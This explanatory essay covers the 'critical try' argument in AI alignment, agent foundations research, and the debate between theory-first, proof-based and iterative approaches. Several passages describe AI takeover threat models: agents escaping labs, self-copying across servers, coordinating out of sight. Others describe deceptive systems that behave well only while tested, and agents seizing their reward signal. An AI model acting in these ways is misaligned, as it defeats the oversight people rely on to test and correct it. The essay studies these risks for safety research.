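# Theory-First and Proof-Based AI Alignment as Bets on a Single Critical Try

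## What a single critical try means, and what theory-first and proof-based approaches are

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as people intend. Some researchers hold that humanity will get one chance to align an AI system powerful enough to take control from humans, and that we should therefore understand why an alignment method works before relying on it in such a system. This is the theory-first view, and its best-known proponent is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Proof-based approaches overlap with this view but require a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated safety condition under stated assumptions.

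### Background

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as the tendency of an AI system to apply its abilities in ways that fit what people intend or value, or the norms they hold. The people in question may be the system's developers, its users or society as a whole. The definition separates what a system can do from what it tends to do, so a very capable system can be badly aligned.

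Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are learned systems, meaning their behaviour comes from training a neural network on data rather than from rules their designers wrote. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units. During training, an algorithm runs the network on enormous numbers of examples and adjusts the strengths of the connections to reduce its errors. Nobody chooses these strengths individually or can work out the network's behaviour by reading them as a programmer reads code. Bengio and colleagues report that the inner workings of these models remain poorly understood.

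Developers rely heavily on testing, which is weakened by distribution shift, when the conditions in which a system is used differ from those in which it was trained or tested. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate on similar roads is probably below one per million miles. If human drivers then get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, that estimate may no longer hold, even though the car hasn't changed. A learned system can also pick up a goal that fits all its training data but is wrong on new data, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers of powerful AI should assume that the distribution will shift, because using such AI will itself create unprecedented situations.

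Formal verification, the main alternative to testing in ordinary computing, means proving mathematically that a program or design satisfies a precise specification. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, a proof can cover every input the specification allows. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small innermost part of an operating system, which keeps programs from interfering with one another). By 2009, its developers had proved that its source code did what its specification described. The seL4 project reports that the proof now extends to the binary code the processor runs, and that a further proof shows the specification implies that nobody can change or read data without permission.

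### The critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, popularised the phrase "first critical try". He defined it in 2022, in the third item of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks) will kill everyone. He writes that we have to get alignment right on the first try at operating at a "dangerous" level of intelligence, where a misaligned system kills everybody and nobody is left to try again. His examples of dangerous systems include one that is able and authorised to build molecular machinery, one that could get onto the internet without authorisation and pay somebody to mix the ingredients for such machinery, and one that could write something smarter than itself and run it on computers it had hacked.

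In the same item, Yudkowsky concedes that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems, whose failures they will survive. At the critical try, they lose the chance to learn from the worst errors. He does not call alignment impossible in principle. He thinks that with unlimited retries, humanity would learn within a hundred years which ideas work. But he expects neither the retries nor the hundred years, since he guesses that two years after one actor becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to.

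Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has long argued with Yudkowsky, replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that the first critical try has to go right, but objects that Yudkowsky often moves from there to the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before it. The written definition does not include that stronger claim. Their real disagreement is over how much researchers can learn from weaker systems, which is a separate question.

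"Dangerous level of intelligence" is still rather loose. Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) replaces it with a decisive strategic advantage, which is the ability of one AI system, or several together, to take control from humanity if they try. The critical try is then the first time a system or set of systems with that ability operates, and nobody could correct a bad enough failure afterwards. This is a question about alignment because, from that point, people's safety depends on what the AI chooses to do and no longer on the limits of what it can do.

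Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, separates four kinds of decisive strategic advantage:

- Unilateral: a single AI agent could take over without help from any other. (Many copies of one system count as a single agent if they share a history and work towards the same ends.)
- Coordination: a set of agents could take over by acting together, and they are in a position to act together.
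- Short-term correlation: if a set of agents all sought power in harmful ways within a fairly short period, without coordinating, nearly all humans would end up disempowered.
- Long-term correlation: the same outcome would follow even if the agents' separate bids for power were spread over a long period.

Most people picture the unilateral kind of advantage, and Carlsmith thinks we may be able to avoid it altogether by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to any one system. But this may require other AIs. Defending against a superhuman AI hacker may take a superhuman AI defender, and supervising an assistant whose behaviour no human can follow may take another AI. If agents B, C and D keep agent A in check, the four together may well hold the power that none of them holds alone, which would replace a unilateral advantage with a coordination one.

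That exchange is still worth something, because the agents would need a way to coordinate, and people could try to deny them any channel that people cannot monitor, though Carlsmith expects this to be difficult with highly superintelligent agents. But cutting the channels does nothing about correlation. One agent might escape from a laboratory and copy itself across servers in one country, and another might do the same elsewhere without having heard of the first. People may have recovered from the first escape if the second comes six months later, but perhaps not if it comes within days. A war, a natural disaster, or the sight of one agent attempting to seize power could make such an attempt attractive to many agents at once. Of the two kinds of correlation advantage, a long-term one would be more alarming if it existed, since even loosely timed failures would be enough. It is also easier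 to prevent, because people have more time to notice and correct each failure.

Carlsmith warns against taking the word "try" to mean a known moment at which somebody presses a button. Any takeover attempt has some probability of success, so there may be no single system that first becomes able to take over, only a series of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last. People may not know that the critical try is under way. Surviving it would not end the risk, because somebody can then build a stronger system.

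### When a critical try should worry anyone

Carlsmith gives the example of sipping from a bottle of water you have bought. The sip is a critical try in his sense because you are acting on the assumption that the water contains no deadly poison, and if that is false, you will die and can't learn from the mistake. This doesn't worry anyone, because poison is so unlikely. He says the same of a small, novel experiment near a supervolcano. If it set off an eruption that ended humanity, nobody would get a second attempt, but if all the evidence is against that happening, the finality of the outcome is not much of a reason to avoid the experiment.

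A critical try is therefore worrying only if failure is reasonably likely, and the definition doesn't specify how likely failure is. Yudkowsky believes failure is close to certain with present techniques. That belief needs separate support, and a reader can accept everything in the previous section without sharing it.

People can sometimes prepare for a first try. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, a complicated technical feat that people got right the first time by working in lower-stakes settings similar enough to the real one to learn from. He thinks the core worry is that AI may not allow this kind of preparation, for instance because a system with bad motives would behave well while people were studying it. Someone could reject that claim and still accept that there will be a critical try.

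He adds in a footnote that, contrary to a common way of talking, not knowing whether a try will end in disaster is different from needing great skill to avoid one. If ordinary training never produced AI systems that fake good behaviour to gain power later, every way of proceeding would have been safe, and the builders would have succeeded without solving anything. They would still have taken an appalling gamble if they had good reason to think otherwise at the time.

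### Understanding, proof and real-world safety

People discussing "provably safe AI" tend to conflate understanding a system before building it, proving that it has some property, and proving that it is safe in the world.

Bridges show that a better theory can make a technology much more reliable without proving it safe. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. Better materials presumably helped too.

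MIRI had something similar in mind for AI. *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015) cites Claude Shannon, who in 1950 described how a computer could play perfect chess. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, came forty-six years later and did not search the full tree of possible games as Shannon's ideal player would. But the theory supplied concepts, such as the game tree and methods for searching it. Formal understanding of alignment was likewise meant to give builders the ideas they would need to see why a design should work, rather than a program to run. MIRI also regarded extensive testing as essential.

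A proof establishes a particular statement, which may leave out what matters. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) gives examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system would require the ability to factor a very large number, which mathematicians assume, but have not proved, to be hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the system would be much easier to break if an attacker could trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's theorem was still true, but it did not cover that attack. Other attackers have broken encryption by measuring the electricity a computer uses. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. A "provably secure" digital signature scheme from 2007 was broken two years later because of an error that nobody had noticed in its four-page proof.

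Safety in the physical world is a still stronger condition, and no proof establishes it without assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the kernel's guarantees to hold. About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code in the ARM version have to be correct, as do some 1,200 lines of start-up code, which the proof leaves out. The hardware has to work as the model predicts, and if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the guarantee no longer holds. The confidentiality proof also does not cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations. The developers aren't embarrassed by such a list. Most of the benefit of formal verification is that anyone who wants to trust the kernel can examine a few specific assumptions instead of many thousands of lines of code.

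Theory-first and proof-based thinking can each exist without the other. Yudkowsky says explicitly that he is not asking for "provable" alignment. He would accept a powerful AI that did some enormous and useful engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people, and he says he doesn't care what method is used, as long as there is good reason to believe the result. Dalrymple and colleagues, by contrast, would let the AI itself remain uninterpretable, provided a separate component can prove that its outputs are acceptable.

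MIRI's position was closer to proof in its earlier years. The 2013 essay says that an AI with proven correctness might work, but that without it, "it definitely won't work". Even then, the staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly", and they did not expect to verify a whole system, possibly just its top layer of control. The essay also reproduces a 2005 remark by Yudkowsky that explains the appeal of proof. If the underlying logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. By contrast, an AI that rewrites itself ten thousand times, with an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of a fatal mistake at each rewrite, has about a 63% chance of making at least one.

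### Four responses

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research into how an agent that is part of its world can reason, decide, change itself and accept correction. Soares and Fallenstein set out this programme at MIRI in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of designs in which a verifier checks an AI's outputs against a safety specification (a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable), relative to a world model (a mathematical description of how those outputs affect the AI's surroundings). Learning by iteration, which Christiano defends, means building and testing successive systems and using survivable failures to prepare for one that people might not survive. The remaining position is to halt development until understanding improves. This is a form of what Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI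 development for the sake of safety*, calls capability restraint, as distinct from making AI safer or getting better at judging its risks.

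## The argument from one try to theory first

The four responses part ways at different steps of the same argument:

1. At some point, people will no longer be able to correct a bad enough failure.
2. Observations of weaker systems do not settle how systems past that point will behave.
3. Knowing why a method works carries across that change better than a record that it has worked.
4. People can gain such knowledge in time.

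If all four are true, researchers should work out why an alignment method works before anyone relies on it in a system past that point.

Premises 1 and 2 show only that testing is not enough. Premise 3 is what makes theory the remedy, and premise 4 is what makes the remedy worth pursuing. Somebody who accepts the first three and rejects the fourth should want to stop building, since on their view neither the tests nor the theory will be good enough when the time comes. (All of this assumes that failure is reasonably likely. Otherwise the critical try is no more worrying than Carlsmith's sip of bottled water.)

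### Where the four positions stand

| Position | 1. No correction | 2. Weaker systems don't settle it | 3. Understanding carries over better | 4. In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Has to bet on it |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts for the world model and the proof | Accepts |
| Learning by iteration | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts in part | Does not need it |
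| Halting development | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects at the present pace |

Agent foundations needs all four premises if it is to prevent a disaster, because a theory that arrives after the critical try is too late to help. Guaranteed safe AI relies on a modified form of premise 3. It doesn't require anyone to understand the AI itself, so the world model and the proof about the AI's outputs must hold up in new conditions instead.

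Christiano accepts premise 1 but rejects any version of premise 2 strong enough to support the conclusion. He partly agrees with premise 3. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he predicts that companies will be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they won't have to solve it until it is too late. He therefore thinks we will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. He also says that if the problem is severe and emerges quickly, we would be much better off starting with a plan that seems workable on paper, even though we would still have to adapt it.

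People who want to halt AI development think the knowledge needed for alignment can be found, but not soon enough. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work in practice, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He does not think we are on course to succeed without it. He treats the time limit and the single try as separate difficulties, either of which alone would be a grave threat by historical standards. *The Problem*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, concludes that the main way to avoid catastrophe is not to build superintelligence at all.

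### What retries and test records are worth

Two calculations show why premises 1 and 2 matter. The numbers are the author's own illustrations and are not estimates about real AI systems.

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others. Someone with twenty attempts has about a 12% chance of failing at all of them (0.9^20), and so about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. They needn't be any cleverer, or understand the problem any better, than someone with only one attempt.

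Assuming that the attempts are independent likely overstates the benefit of retrying. If all twenty share a mistake, such as trusting an AI to report its own intentions, the twentieth may be no more likely to succeed than the first. Practice on weaker systems or a good theory could also raise the 10% chance that a single attempt succeeds. But to match twenty independent attempts, either would have to raise it to 88%, which would be difficult.

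The other calculation concerns a system that goes through 3,000 independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate were 0.1% per trial, it would have only about a 5% chance of a record that clean, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. (The rule of thumb is three divided by the number of trials.) That bound applies to later use only if conditions resemble those of the trials. If they don't, the calculation puts no limit on the failure rate.

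An AI may be able to tell a test from real use, which most machines can't. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, imagines a spacecraft whose software contains a variable called "is_test". It has to be 1 during every test and is 0 only when live astronauts are on board. It affects many other computations, and nobody can read the code. Such a spacecraft could pass all 3,000 trials and fail on its first crewed flight, and another 3,000 trials would not help. Engineers can normally replace an astronaut with a dummy of the same weight because nothing in a rocket checks whether it is being tested.

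### Two space probes and the Maginot Line

Kokotajlo was commenting on Yudkowsky's May 2026 essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human). Its tone is angry. Yudkowsky thinks many people in AI safety have spent years refuting a claim he never made, and he uses three historical cases to try to clarify the one he did make.

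Viking 1 had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its engineers had foreseen faults like this and built the lander to accept software updates by radio. On 11 November 1982, they sent an update meant to stop the battery from discharging too far. It accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another update.

The Viking case bears on premise 1, to which a natural answer is that people will keep some means of correcting an AI or shutting it down. Yudkowsky replies that such a mechanism counteracts the underlying problem without removing it, much as wings hold up an aeroplane without making it weightless. If the mechanism itself is faulty, people are no better off than they would have been without it. Unlike Viking's antenna, a badly aligned AI might well have an incentive to disable whatever people would use to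 correct it.

Mars Observer cost $813 million and flew for 330 days before NASA lost contact with it, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines over eleven months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had learned from earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no test on the ground reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in space.

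That supports premise 2. It also counts against premise 3, because NASA knew the relevant physics more or less exactly, the machinery was very simple compared with a neural network, and the mission still failed. Yudkowsky acknowledges this but replies that the probe came close to working only because NASA knew the physics. Medieval alchemists had many observations and recipes but never came close to making gold. He thinks today's AI developers resemble alchemists or, more charitably, early metallurgists, who recorded which alloys turned out well but could not predict which new recipes would work because they did not understand the alloys' crystal structure.

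Mars Observer is consistent with premise 3, which claims only that understanding carries over better than a track record, not that it carries over well enough. But the case raises the standard that a theory of alignment would have to meet. If nearly complete knowledge of the physics and years of preparation for that exact mission produced a probe that almost worked, then a partial theory of alignment could easily produce an AI that is almost safe. Nielsen (2026) gives a similar example in *Which Future?*. The designers of Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested in 1954, had a theory that predicted a yield of 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation.

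Sometimes a track record can make a technology much more reliable without much new theory. A former aerospace engineer who commented on *Irretrievability* reports that about half of the cubesats (very small satellites built from off-the-shelf parts) launched up to around 2009 either never made contact or went silent within days. The figure later fell to around 20%. The commenter attributes most of the improvement to a few serious companies launching many copies of one design and to everyone else buying components that had already flown. Each flight of a component is in effect another try for the company that makes it. This is a fair point against the view that reliability comes only from understanding, but it depends on premise 1 being false for cubesats, since the manufacturer is still there to build another when one fails.

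The remaining case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building in 1929. The French left gaps in them, including the forested Ardennes, where commanders thought a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, leaving time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through too quickly for that, and France fell.

An undertaking as a whole can allow only one try even though most of its parts allow several. Yudkowsky illustrates this with invented French officials who deny that they have only one try against Germany. They say that there will be many clashes between French and German soldiers, and losing one won't lose the war. They have also fought Germany once already, and they expect the invasion to be gradual, one battalion after another, so they can learn as it happens. Most of this is true, but it doesn't give them a second try at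 the war as a whole. Learning during the invasion also helps little if the invasion takes days and rebuilding the fortifications takes years. In Yudkowsky's more ordinary example, you get many attempts at designing a good athletic shoe but usually only one at building the company that sells it, because at some point the money runs out.

He gives the same answer to people who hope that several superintelligences would keep one another in check. They may be right, but if the arrangement breaks down, everyone dies and nobody can try another. The arrangement is a plan for passing the critical try, so it can't be a reason to think there won't be one.

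One commenter disputes the history, arguing that the Line was meant to make Germany concentrate its forces in one direction, where the French army could meet them in a single decisive battle. In this account, the Line worked, but the French army lost the battle. This objection doesn't affect the point about second chances. A more awkward objection, from another commenter, is that Germany also had only one try and its plan worked, so we can't infer the odds from having a single try. In a war, each side only has to make fewer mistakes than the other, so the starting odds might be about even. The commenter thinks AI is worse because safe tests differ from the real situation and because the problem is so hard. The commenter agrees with Yudkowsky about the difficulty but notes that the essay hardly discusses it.

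Yudkowsky concludes that nobody wise would now try to build superintelligence, not that researchers should work out the theory first. He says that engineers in unforgiving fields succeed mainly by attempting only what their science already implies should work in a straightforward way. An aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that safely confers immortality would refuse, because NASA's methods for making a sound idea reliable are no use without a sound idea to start from. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence is in the same position. The essay therefore supports the first three premises but assumes that the fourth is false.

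### What Yudkowsky denies about mathematics

In a long footnote, Yudkowsky rejects critics' frequent assumption that MIRI wanted to get everything right from pure theory before touching a real system. He says he has "never said anything like this", that MIRI's papers were not an attempt to do so, and that nobody intended to build an AI out of mathematics resembling what was in them. He also says that proving an AI safe "is not a kind of thing that math can do in principle", and that MIRI knew this from the start. He declines to explain again what the mathematics was for, beyond saying that there are other reasons to think mathematically.

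The denial fits MIRI's 2013 warnings about security proofs better than it fits the same essay's claim that an AI without proven correctness "definitely won't work". A commenter on the 2026 essay who had placed Yudkowsky near the "provably safe AI" camp called this a pretty understandable mistake, which seems fair.

Another commenter thinks the footnote concedes too much. The commenter agrees that safety depends on facts about the physical world that mathematics alone can't establish, and that any sane project would run experiments, but points out that cryptographers are in the same position. They prove that a protocol is secure under certain assumptions, then work hard to make the implementation satisfy them, and much of their assurance still comes from the proof. The commenter argues that a sensible civilisation would likewise formally verify at least some critical core of a superintelligence's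 code. The commenter adds that researchers have little chance of generalising correctly from an experiment without a mathematical theory to predict which features of the result should persist in a more powerful system. This is a good reason to believe premise 3, and it supports using theory alongside testing.

### Learning anything and learning enough

Christiano's objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) concerns premise 2. He says Yudkowsky equivocates between having one critical try and being unable to learn anything before it. Christiano agrees that solving a scientific problem without experiments would be incredibly hard. But he thinks alignment researchers can get plenty of feedback, since they already have toy models of alignment failures and standards for interpretability (working out what is going on inside a model) that they can't yet meet. In his view, though,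 nothing forces developers to solve the problem before going ahead. He concludes that the single try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one.

*AGI Ruin* argues that what people learn from weaker systems will carry over badly to stronger ones. Nobody can train an AI by letting it do lethal things and then marking them as errors, so alignment learned in safe conditions has to generalise to dangerous ones. A smarter system will also have options that a weaker one lacked, and problems that developers have patched may come back.

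Yudkowsky expects that one problem with superintelligent AI will be that it deliberately behaves better to deceive the people running it. He estimates that if this problem appears about as early as the average one, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will show up only after it does. He says it "sounds possibly kinda hard" to deal with those in advance, because researchers would have to predict all of the dangerous ones, produce them artificially in weaker systems, and find solutions that still worked when the problems arose on their own.

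Christiano disputes both parts of this. He says that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a sudden leap from low intelligence to high, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. He also thinks that people can study deception in advance. In his view, the order in which problems appear makes little difference to the chance of survival, because people will die if they fail to solve deception, whatever else they have learned, and can go on to study the other problems if they solve it.

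The argument about deception depends on people being able to tell that they have solved it, which is hard because a deceptive system would make the problem look solved. Gradual training makes the next step safer only if each step reveals something about the one after it. A commenter on the 2026 essay points out that if you are afraid a bomb of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere, it doesn't help to test one a tenth as big, and then one two tenths as big. Christiano thinks small steps in training will provide the needed evidence, but the smoothness of the path can't establish that. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, whose comments are mostly unfavourable, still calls his list a reasonable starting point for understanding the dispute, but criticises him for often responding to Yudkowsky without first restating Yudkowsky's view.

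The charge of equivocation came up again when *Irretrievability* appeared. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, collected passages from Christiano, Carlsmith and others and suggested that they all attacked a straw man. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky, saying the question had always been whether we learn *enough* before the critical try. If Alice asks whether she will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, Bob doesn't answer her by saying that selling paintings brings in money. One reader checked Christiano's summary of *AGI Ruin* against the text and judged the summary a mild exaggeration, "25% strawman".

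Several commenters replied that they had already understood this. They said that if the question is whether we learn enough, the disagreement is about how much carries over from weaker systems to dangerous ones, and one of them wrote that the essay contains no argument that could determine the amount. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher whose 2022 comment was among those Habryka had quoted, agreed. He accepts that there will be critical tries, since every level of capability brings some probability of an unrecoverable catastrophe. But he expects preparation with weaker AIs to change that probability substantially. People can study alignment on them, use them to do research, and make the rest of the world harder to attack. How much this helps depends on how long the weaker systems are around, how well people use the time, and how closely those systems resemble their successors. Marks says that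 Yudkowsky often describes ways such preparation could fail but seldom engages with the best reasons for expecting it to work.

The commenters seem to be right about this. The essay's one quantitative argument is that the change from survivable experiments to a real superintelligence will be much bigger than the change from NASA's test chambers to space, which was enough to destroy Mars Observer. But we could accept all of that and still not know how likely failure is. Space agencies have often made the smaller change successfully, and Viking 1 itself landed and ran for six years.

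Yudkowsky makes a better argument when he says that you can't find out whether to trust somebody with a billion dollars by lending them ten. The borrower can work out when stealing would pay, so you learn little from their good behaviour with the ten dollars. Evidence from weaker AI systems could fail to carry over to stronger ones for the same reason. This is a reason to doubt that evidence, but it doesn't establish how much the evidence is worth, and the argument would be much weaker if researchers could see what an AI was planning. Yudkowsky has therefore made a strong case for premise 1 and a weaker one for premise 2.

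### A first try or a last one

Some people object to the word "first" because general AI systems already exist, and the early ones were far too weak to disempower anyone. By the time a system can do so, developers will have had many attempts at aligning its predecessors. If a system does end human control, it would be more natural to call it humanity's last try. A commenter on the 2026 essay remarks that he might as well say our first try at surviving AI was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. If "one try" just means that the outcome is irreversible, the phrase adds nothing to calling AI an extinction risk, since extinction is always irreversible.

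The replies distinguish a "critical" try from a "first" one. One commenter calls a try critical if making it is itself likely to prevent further tries. By this standard, an asteroid on course for Earth mostly sets a time limit. If it is far enough away, people can send a mission, see what went wrong and send another. A shield close to Earth would be different, because nobody could see how well it worked until the asteroid arrived. Launching a superintelligence is critical in this sense, since it could stop people from launching a better one.

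"First", on the other hand, comes in degrees. Kokotajlo contrasts the first rocket to reach orbit, before anything had even left the atmosphere, with a flight to the International Space Station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip safely. Both flights could end in disaster, but only the first involves much that is new. Similarly, an AI system could be the last in a long series and also the first whose failure nobody could correct. Which of these matters more depends on how closely the system resembles the earlier ones, which is the question in premise 2. The objection is right that "first" makes the situation sound new before anyone has shown that it is. The term "critical try" avoids this problem.

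Kokotajlo also doubts that there will be only one critical try. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, something could go irrecoverably wrong at every handover. He guesses that a single critical try, made with the usual overoptimism, would go well about two thirds of the time. If two such tries were independent, at least one would fail about 56% of the time, and he thinks competition between companies makes the real odds much worse. People could improve the odds by first running realistic tests that the AI can't recognise as tests, so that the critical try is less unfamiliar. Monitoring and layers of redundancy could also make the try less critical by keeping a failure survivable.

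## Agent foundations: what the research sought and what it found

Agent foundations was MIRI's attempt to supply the understanding that premise 3 calls for. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the agenda along with six supporting papers, on topics including corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) and how a reasoner should handle mathematical questions it can't yet answer. MIRI gave the agenda its present title in 2016 to distinguish it from a new agenda about machine learning. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) says the staff would split their time about equally between the two.

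### Why study an agent nobody will build?

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would not have found this trick on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expect much more intelligent systems to find much stranger shortcuts. They therefore think that good behaviour in tests, plus a gut feeling that it will continue, isn't enough. They want to know exactly what problem a system is supposed to solve, and why this particular system should solve it. People can work on the first question today, but the second has to wait until somebody builds the system.

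Like *MIRI's Approach*, they use the example of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, could not be a machine. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. He was right that the Turk was a fraud, but he lacked Shannon's game tree, without which it would be hard to explain why a practical chess program should play well.

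Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that people could start making progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that would help with alignment in particular. They also wanted problems that people couldn't safely hand over to an AI. Corrigibility is a clear example, because an AI with reasons to deceive its programmers would be a poor assistant in working out how to make AIs honest. They concede that some of the research might make it easier to build intelligent systems in general.

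Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue that MIRI published in 2018, explains the use of idealised agents by analogy. In a world with aeroplanes but no Newtonian mechanics or calculus, a researcher called Beth is trying to work out how an ideal cannon, on a perfectly round Earth with no air, could fire a ball that never lands. Her critic Alfonso objects that nobody is going to reach the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but she studies cannonballs because her mathematics can describe their paths exactly, whereas it can't even rule out that a realistic rocket would fly around the Earth in a square. Anybody who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so she is alarmed that nobody can solve it.

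Beth doesn't think a theorem will make her certain where a real rocket will end up. But if she could prove that a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum, engineers might add steering jets to deal with everything the theorem left out. She wants to raise the chance of success from roughly zero, not from 99% to 100%. Mathematics also lets people find mistakes in each other's designs. If somebody has an enormous flowchart of gears and rudders and answers every worry by saying their rocket won't do that, nobody can prove them wrong.

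This is a good explanation of how idealised work could help, but it doesn't show whether MIRI chose the right idealisations. We know orbiting cannonballs are relevant to reaching the Moon because we already have Newton's physics. Beth admits she can't be sure in advance which questions matter. A reply, *an extended rocket alignment analogy*, accepts that Newton's mechanics would be very useful to people trying to reach the Moon, but points out that they would face many other problems at least as hard as the theory.

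Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update: our new research directions*, calls the kind of progress Beth wants "deconfusion", which roughly means making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. In 1700, even the best mathematicians were confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity. Students today can avoid that confusion because Georg Cantor and others worked out coherent concepts and passed them on. Soares thinks people are still confused in this way about "optimisation" and "aiming" in AI. He says that if pressed to explain these terms, he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense himself.

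He finds this worrying because nobody needs coherent concepts to build a powerful AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it, and humans ended up pursuing things like video games and birth control instead of the reproductive success evolution had selected for. Training a neural network could go wrong in the same way.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether any deconfusion is happening. Soares admits that they have to judge mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from practical demonstrations. He quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who says that without the concept of deconfusion, most of MIRI's efforts would seem inane to her.

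Supporters have also disagreed about how the research is supposed to help. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguish four arguments:

- Incidental utility: the research helps with some safety questions, whether or not it is the best thing to work on.
- Deconfusion: alignment is hopeless unless people become less confused about agents, though they may not need a precise theory.
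- Precise specification: researchers can find a theory precise enough to build at least one aligned AI from the ground up.
- Prediction: researchers can find a theory precise enough to predict roughly what any AI will do, even one that works in ways nobody understands.

A theory need only work for one AI to support precise specification, but it must work for all AIs to support prediction. Only prediction would apply directly to an already trained neural network, and critics doubt that such networks are the kind of agent the theory describes. The rocket dialogue and Soares's essay mostly argue for deconfusion. Deconfusion requires less of the theory, but it is also harder to say what would count as failure.

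### Embedded agency

Many of the programme's problems arise because a real agent is part of the world it acts on, while standard theory assumes it is separate. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 model of prediction, an agent receives bits one at a time from its environment and predicts the next ones. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Marcus Hutter extended this in 2000 to agents that also act and receive rewards. In both models the agent sits outside the world and exchanges signals with it, like somebody playing a video game.

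An agent that did very well by Hutter's standard would be good at maximizing its reward signal. Soares and Fallenstein expect such an agent to seize control of the signal instead of doing whatever the signal was meant to reward. One alternative is to score the agent on the state of the world, such as how much diamond it contains. But then somebody has to identify the diamond in the agent's model of the world, which may be very hard if the programmers described diamond in terms of atoms and the model uses quantum physics.

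Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then both at MIRI, sorted the difficulties into four problems in *Embedded Agency*:

- Decision theory: the agent has to compare actions it could take, but it is itself part of the world it is reasoning about, and it will actually take only one of them.
- Embedded world-models: the agent has to model a world that is bigger than itself and contains it.
- Robust delegation: the agent has to build, or turn into, something more intelligent that still pursues the original goal. People who build an AI are in the same position.
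- Subsystem alignment: the agent's own parts may work towards different ends.

Corrigibility and the Löbian obstacle both fall under robust delegation. Logical induction falls under embedded world-models, where MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) places uncertainty about mathematics. Soares's 2018 list of MIRI's conceptual progress includes an early statement of the subsystem alignment problem but no solution.

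Agent foundations research has produced a partial result in decision theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When a computer program plays against an exact copy of itself, standard causal reasoning recommends defecting, because neither copy can physically affect the other. But the copies must make the same choice, so the program gets a better outcome by cooperating. Making this argument precise requires saying what would follow if a program did something it doesn't in fact do, and nobody has a satisfactory general way to do that. The problem is even harder if the other player runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

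In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues found programs that read each other's source code and cooperate based on what they can prove about each other, without becoming easy to exploit. The result applies to programs that can be inspected this way, and it does not provide a general theory of what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

### The shutdown problem

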